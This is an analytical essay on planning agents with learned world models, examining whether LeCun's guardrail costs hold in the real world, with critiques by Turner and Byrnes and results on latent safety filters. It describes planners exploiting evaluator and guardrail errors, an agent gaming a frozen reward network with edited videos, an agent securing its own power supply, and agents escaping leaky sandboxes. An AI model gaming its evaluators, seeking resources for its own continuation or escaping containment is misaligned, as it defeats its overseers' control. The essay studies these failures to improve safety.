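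In experiments with a real robot, the clearest sign of exploitation is still the distorted box in the predictions of Suh, Yang and colleagues, who also planned with gradients. Agrawal and colleagues, who retrained current image-based models, say it is still unclear whether gradient planning with them can run reliably on hardware at a reasonable frequency.

### Separating replanning from early stopping

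On Wall, one more measurement would go a long way. Tian and colleagues' results fill three of the four cells in this table of success rates:

| Iterations per search | One plan | Two plans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 88% |
| 30 | 39% | Not reported |

If the second 30-iteration plan solved 39% of the remaining problems, matching the first plan's success rate, the missing figure would be about 63%. That would mean much of the success with replanning depends on stopping each search early. If it solved three-quarters of them, as the second plan did after ten iterations, the figure would be about 84%, which would mean replanning can repair most of the damage from searching too long.

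The same test with Adam should keep the learning rate fixed and compare one search of 100 steps, one of 300, and replanned episodes using each search length. Every agent should have the same time to act. For example, an agent could execute one block of a five-block plan, replan the remaining four, and continue until it has executed five blocks. Any advantage over a single five-block plan would then come from the new observations and the extra searches, not from a longer episode.

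A test of Boney and colleagues' argument should run each replanning agent once with warm starts and once with fresh ones, using the same number of steps per search. After every search, it should also execute the full remaining plan in a copy of the simulator to show whether the gap between predicted and true cost grows as the agent keeps reusing its plan. The final result alone could hide many bad plans, because the agent executes only the first block of each.

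## Whether limits set inside the model hold in the world

Replanning cannot undo damage the agent has already done, so a designer may want to rule out harmful plans before the agent acts. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs the start-up AMI Labs, proposes to do this inside the planner. His agents would search only for plans that satisfy guardrails, which are cost terms that rise when a predicted state is dangerous. Critics answer that the search can find plans that the agent's own networks rate as safe but that are actually dangerous.

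### LeCun's case

The proposal dates from LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which describes an agent with a world model, a planner and a cost module. The cost of a state $s$ is

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i \, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j \, TC_j(s)$$

The intrinsic costs $IC_i$ are hard-wired and might register excessive force, dangerous heat, a low battery or a person in pain. The terms $TC_j$ are trained critic networks that predict future intrinsic costs so that the agent needs fewer rollouts. Another module sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ for each task. The planner adds up the costs of the predicted states and can lower the total by gradient descent.

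LeCun insists that training must not alter the intrinsic costs, because the agent could otherwise drift towards bad behaviour. He considers an objective easier to engineer and more robust than a complete set of behaviours, since the agent can find another way to meet the objective when conditions change. A world model also lets an agent make its mistakes in simulation rather than in the world. For example, a driver who roughly understands how cars move will slow down for a bend without first having to skid off the road.

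LeCun has kept to this design in his recent statements. The lecture slides in his *World Models* (2026) attach guardrail costs to the predicted states, describe a search for actions "subject to safety guardrails", and present DINO-WM and LeWorldModel as world models of the right kind. He contrasts such agents with language models, which in his view act without predicting the consequences. Brown University (2026) quotes him as calling that potentially dangerous. His strongest claim, in a post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), is that the system, by construction, must fulfil its goal and abide by the guardrails.

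LeCun treats the remaining risk as an engineering problem and, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, compares it to aeroplane safety. When Forlini (2026) asked him in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* about AI agents that had hacked outside systems, he called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents. The incidents show that a limit can fail because its designers misjudged how it would work in practice, though they do not test LeCun's architecture, which works differently.

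### Two errors that a guardrail can hide

Suppose a robot has to push a glass as far right as it can along a table that ends at 100 cm, but not past 90 cm. If the guardrail is one term in a weighted sum, as in the 2022 design, the planner can accept a violation in return for more reward. With a reward of 1 per centimetre and a penalty of $u(x-90)^2$ beyond the limit, the highest-scoring position is $90 + 1/(2u)$. At $u = 0.1$, the planner chooses 95 cm, which is 5 cm past the limit. A planner that rejects every plan with a predicted violation avoids this, so LeCun's claim requires strict constraints.

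Even then, the planner applies the constraint to predicted states. Let $g$ be the guardrail's score and $h$ the true one, with values above zero meaning a violation. If $\hat z_t$ is the predicted state and $z_t$ the real one, then

$$h(z_t) = g(\hat z_t) + \big[g(z_t) - g(\hat z_t)\big] + \big[h(z_t) - g(z_t)\big]$$

The constraint keeps only the first term at or below zero. The first bracket is the effect of the world model's error, and the second is the guardrail's own error.

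In the first row of the table, the guardrail is correct, but the glass slides 20% farther than the model predicts. In the second row, the model's predictions are perfect, but the guardrail, a network trained on labelled photographs, wrongly accepts positions up to 97 cm.

| | Predicted position (cm) | Real position (cm) | Guardrail score of prediction | Guardrail score of outcome | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
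| Wrong prediction | 90 | 108 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong guardrail | 97 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

In the first case, the glass falls off the table and the agent's guardrail detects the violation once it happens. Retraining on new recordings can then correct the model. In the second case, the guardrail classifies even the real outcome as acceptable, so neither replanning nor retraining on outcomes will reveal the error. A person has to look at the glass and label the outcome as a violation.

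The task pushes the glass up to the limit in both cases. This is common, because the best permitted plan often lies on the boundary of what the guardrail allows, where even a slightly optimistic prediction leads to a violation. The optimised plan for Boney and colleagues' reactor kept the pressure within its limit in the model but not in the simulator.

A hard-wired guardrail does not necessarily avoid the second error. A rule such as "keep the temperature below 60 degrees" needs a temperature value, but a latent state has no coordinate for temperature, so a trained network has to extract it. The encoder may also have discarded the relevant detail. If a cracked glass and an intact one have the same latent state, no guardrail can distinguish them. LeCun's models are designed to leave out unpredictable details, and they leave out more at higher levels of abstraction. His slides place guardrails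 at every level, which helps if the lowest level retains the relevant detail.

### The argument against optimising evaluations

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 against agents that search for the plan an evaluator scores highest, a class that includes LeCun's. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and their evaluator estimates how many diamonds a clever person would expect a plan to yield. Turner argues that an agent built to maximise this estimate is aligned with the estimate and only nominally with diamonds. If one plan has the higher estimate but another would yield more diamonds, the agent chooses the one with the higher estimate.

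The argument does not depend on an error in the world model, since the second row of the table is enough. A better evaluator makes fewer mistakes, but a more capable agent searches more thoroughly for them. Turner therefore advises against directing a very capable agent by having it maximise someone's valuation of its plans. The alternative is an agent that tries to obtain diamonds rather than high ratings. One participant in the discussion of his argument compared this with a person who wants a million dollars. That person could devise a plan to make themselves falsely believe they had the money, but has no reason to, because the plan would not bring in any money.

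One critic replied that planning against a learned objective is sometimes unavoidable. An agent that can neither copy existing behaviour nor practise at length has to rely on its world model, which contains no true reward to optimise. The critic saw excessive optimisation as the main danger and pointed to Go programs as a success. But unlike an agent planning in a kitchen, a Go program has the exact rules, so it can search without prediction errors. It can also correct its evaluator against the true results of finished games.

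Another reply was that plans have to be evaluated correctly whatever the agent's design, which is true, but how much has to be correct depends on the search. An agent that considers every possible plan needs an evaluator with no exploitable errors anywhere, while an agent that considers a few plausible plans needs one that is right about those. In the AntMaze tests of Liu and colleagues, two gradient steps on each proposed plan worked better than twenty, which supports this distinction. Turner's argument is therefore strongest against a powerful, unrestricted search, and LeCun's design does not specify how far the search should go.

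### Byrnes's critique of the cost module

*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) examines what the hard-wired costs would contain. LeCun's examples include hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that must avoid an empty battery has a reason to secure its own power supply, in case people decline to recharge it. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to try to keep running and control resources, because both make almost any goal easier to reach.

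LeCun also suggests costs that fall when the agent perceives joy in people nearby. He gives no details, so Byrnes supplies a plausible version. In it, people rate each frame of video from the robot's cameras on questions such as whether someone is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the designers then freeze the network and install it as an intrinsic cost.

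Byrnes expects this to fail even if the network predicts the ratings perfectly, because people strapped to beds on a morphine drip might score very well. He also identifies two problems of generalisation. The frozen network has to score situations unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to predict costs for plans unlike any the agent has tried. The agent's search makes both problems adversarial. In one of his examples, an agent edits videos of happy people and discovers that certain textures raise the network's score far above that of any real scene. Freezing the network prevents drift, but it also preserves the network's errors and gives the search a fixed target.

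One reader replied that LeCun's cost module receives latent states, not raw video. Byrnes answered that this might make the first problem milder but would leave the second, and that people would find latent states harder to label. The meaning of those states may also change as the world model learns, while the cost module has to stay fixed. Another reader proposed treating "immutable" as "very slow to change". Engineers would then update the costs and the world model only between versions, giving people years to keep track. A third suggested pretraining the network on large amounts of video. Byrnes agreed that any competent team would do so, but did not think that was the difficult part.

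Byrnes considers penalizing an agent for unfamiliar plans. He finds the idea promising but expects the obvious versions to cripple the agent's ability to learn and do research. Boney and colleagues saw a small version of this trade-off when their agents' progress stalled in Half-cheetah.

LeCun accepts that the choice of costs matters. According to The Decoder, he thinks the alignment of a machine's morality will depend on how people define its goals and guardrails. He and Byrnes disagree about how hard it is to define them, and the difficulty probably varies with the guardrail. Engineers can directly test a force limit on a robot arm because a sensor measures the force. Byrnes's objection is much stronger for guardrails meant to protect human welfare, which no sensor measures.

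### Safety margins

Engineers usually deal with uncertain predictions by staying well inside the limit. The decomposition shows how large the margin has to be. Suppose the prediction $k$ steps ahead is wrong by at most $E_k$, the guardrail score changes by at most $L_g$ per unit of distance, and the guardrail's own error is at most $\delta$. Then any plan with

$$g(\hat z_{1+k}) \;\le\; -\,(L_g E_k + \delta)$$

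at every step is safe in reality. Robust control is the branch of engineering that works this way: the designer assumes a set of possible errors and accepts only plans that remain safe under the worst of them.

Suppose the robot moves the glass in five pushes, with an assumed error of at most 2 cm per push. If earlier errors carry over without growing, the margin is 10 cm, and the planner has to stop at a predicted 80 cm. If each push doubles the existing error before adding its own, the margin is 62 cm and the limit drops to 28 cm, which leaves the robot little room to do its job.

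The guarantee also depends on the assumed error being large enough. With the model that underestimates every movement by a sixth, a predicted 80 cm is really 96 cm, still over the limit. The real error was 3.2 cm per push, and the margin should have been 15 cm. An error bound measured on recorded transitions may again be too small for the plans an optimiser finds.

Hidden errors are not always the main cause of accidents. In Younger's test, the model had predicted nearly all the violations. The planners had found no permitted plan and, because the robot had no safe fallback, acted anyway. A wider margin would have made permitted plans even harder to find.

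### Safety filters in latent space

A safety filter provides such a fallback. It leaves the planner or policy alone, checks each proposed action, and replaces it if it would lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, build filters of this kind on a world model that learns from images. A classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on labelled recordings, is negative in failure states. From it, the method learns a safety value $V$ entirely inside the world model:

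$$V(z_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t) + \gamma \min\Big\{ \ell(z_t),\; \max_{a} V(\hat z_{t+1}) \Big\}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. Because of the minimum, $V$ measures how near to failure the robot will come at its closest, even if it always takes the safest action. If the proposed action leads to a state with $V$ below a small threshold, the filter replaces it with the action that leads to the highest $V$.

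This filter is only as reliable as the world model's predictions. In one example, a simulated car steers into a forbidden region that the training data do not cover. The model predicts that the car jumps out of the region to a safe place, so the filter does not detect the danger. A novelty test on the predicted state tends to miss this too, as it did on Wall and Cube.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy therefore treat uncertain transitions as failures. Several networks predict the next latent state, and a measure of their disagreement, $u$, enters the failure score:

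$$\tilde\ell = \min\big\{\, \ell(z),\; \kappa\,(\epsilon - u) \,\big\}$$

The score becomes negative when $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$, and the constant $\kappa$ sets the scale. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets $\epsilon$ using held-out recordings to limit how often the filter flags ordinary trajectories. The method does not limit how many hazards the filter misses.

The first test of the filter used a car whose training data never included the dangerous region. The filter recognised 95% of unsafe states, compared with 56% for a version that measured novelty from the latent state alone and 87% for one that used the state and action together. Raising the filter's threshold by 0.3 reduced the share it recognised from 95% to 43%.

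In the next test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table shows the results, in percent, from 1,000 starting positions. The last column is the share of actions the filter replaced.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
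| Known failures and uncertainty | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| The same, with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

The ordinary filter prevented about a quarter of the failures and the uncertainty-aware filter about half, a difference too large to be chance. Filtering with the cruder uncertainty measure, which does not separate random variation from lack of knowledge, was about as safe but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. Even the best filters allowed a failure in roughly one attempt in five, so the limit is far from guaranteed.

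Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy say their method does not guarantee zero failures. Predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations, and the separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's real uncertainty. They also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it.

In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says future systems should predict how reliable their predictions are. He wants agents to use this information to be curious, trying actions whose outcomes are uncertain and correcting their models. A safety filter uses the same information to block those actions. An agent that has to be both curious and safe therefore needs some other way to tell which uncertain actions are harmless.

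### Evidence from real machines and a decisive test

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy also tried their filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower and place them on top. They used 720 training trajectories, 90 of them failures. When a person steered the arm, the filter allowed careful tilting and pulling but intervened against erratic movements. When they replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, it fell less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the ordinary one.

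This is good evidence that a learned limit can prevent real accidents, but the proposed actions came from a person or a recording, not from an optimiser searching for actions that the filter would wrongly approve. In LeCun's design, the planner searches against the guardrails at every step, much as it would against a learned check in its objective. The number of trials also limits what such tests can establish. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and aeroplane safety standards are far stricter than that.

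A decisive experiment would use a simulator that records every real violation. CEM and gradient descent would plan under strict guardrails, with budgets ranging from a few steps to thousands. Only plans that satisfy every guardrail in the model would be executed. The experimenters would then apply the same guardrails to the real outcomes and compare the results with the simulator's record. When the simulator records a violation, the error lies in the world model if the guardrail detects the violation in the real outcome, and in the guardrail if it does not.

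LeCun's position would gain support if violations stayed rare as the search budget grew, and better models and modest margins made them rarer. Turner and Byrnes's concern would gain support if violations became more frequent with more search, especially those that the guardrail misses even when applied to the real outcome. The experiment should include both a guardrail close to a sensor reading, such as a force limit, and one that people can define only through examples, such as whether a person nearby looks distressed.
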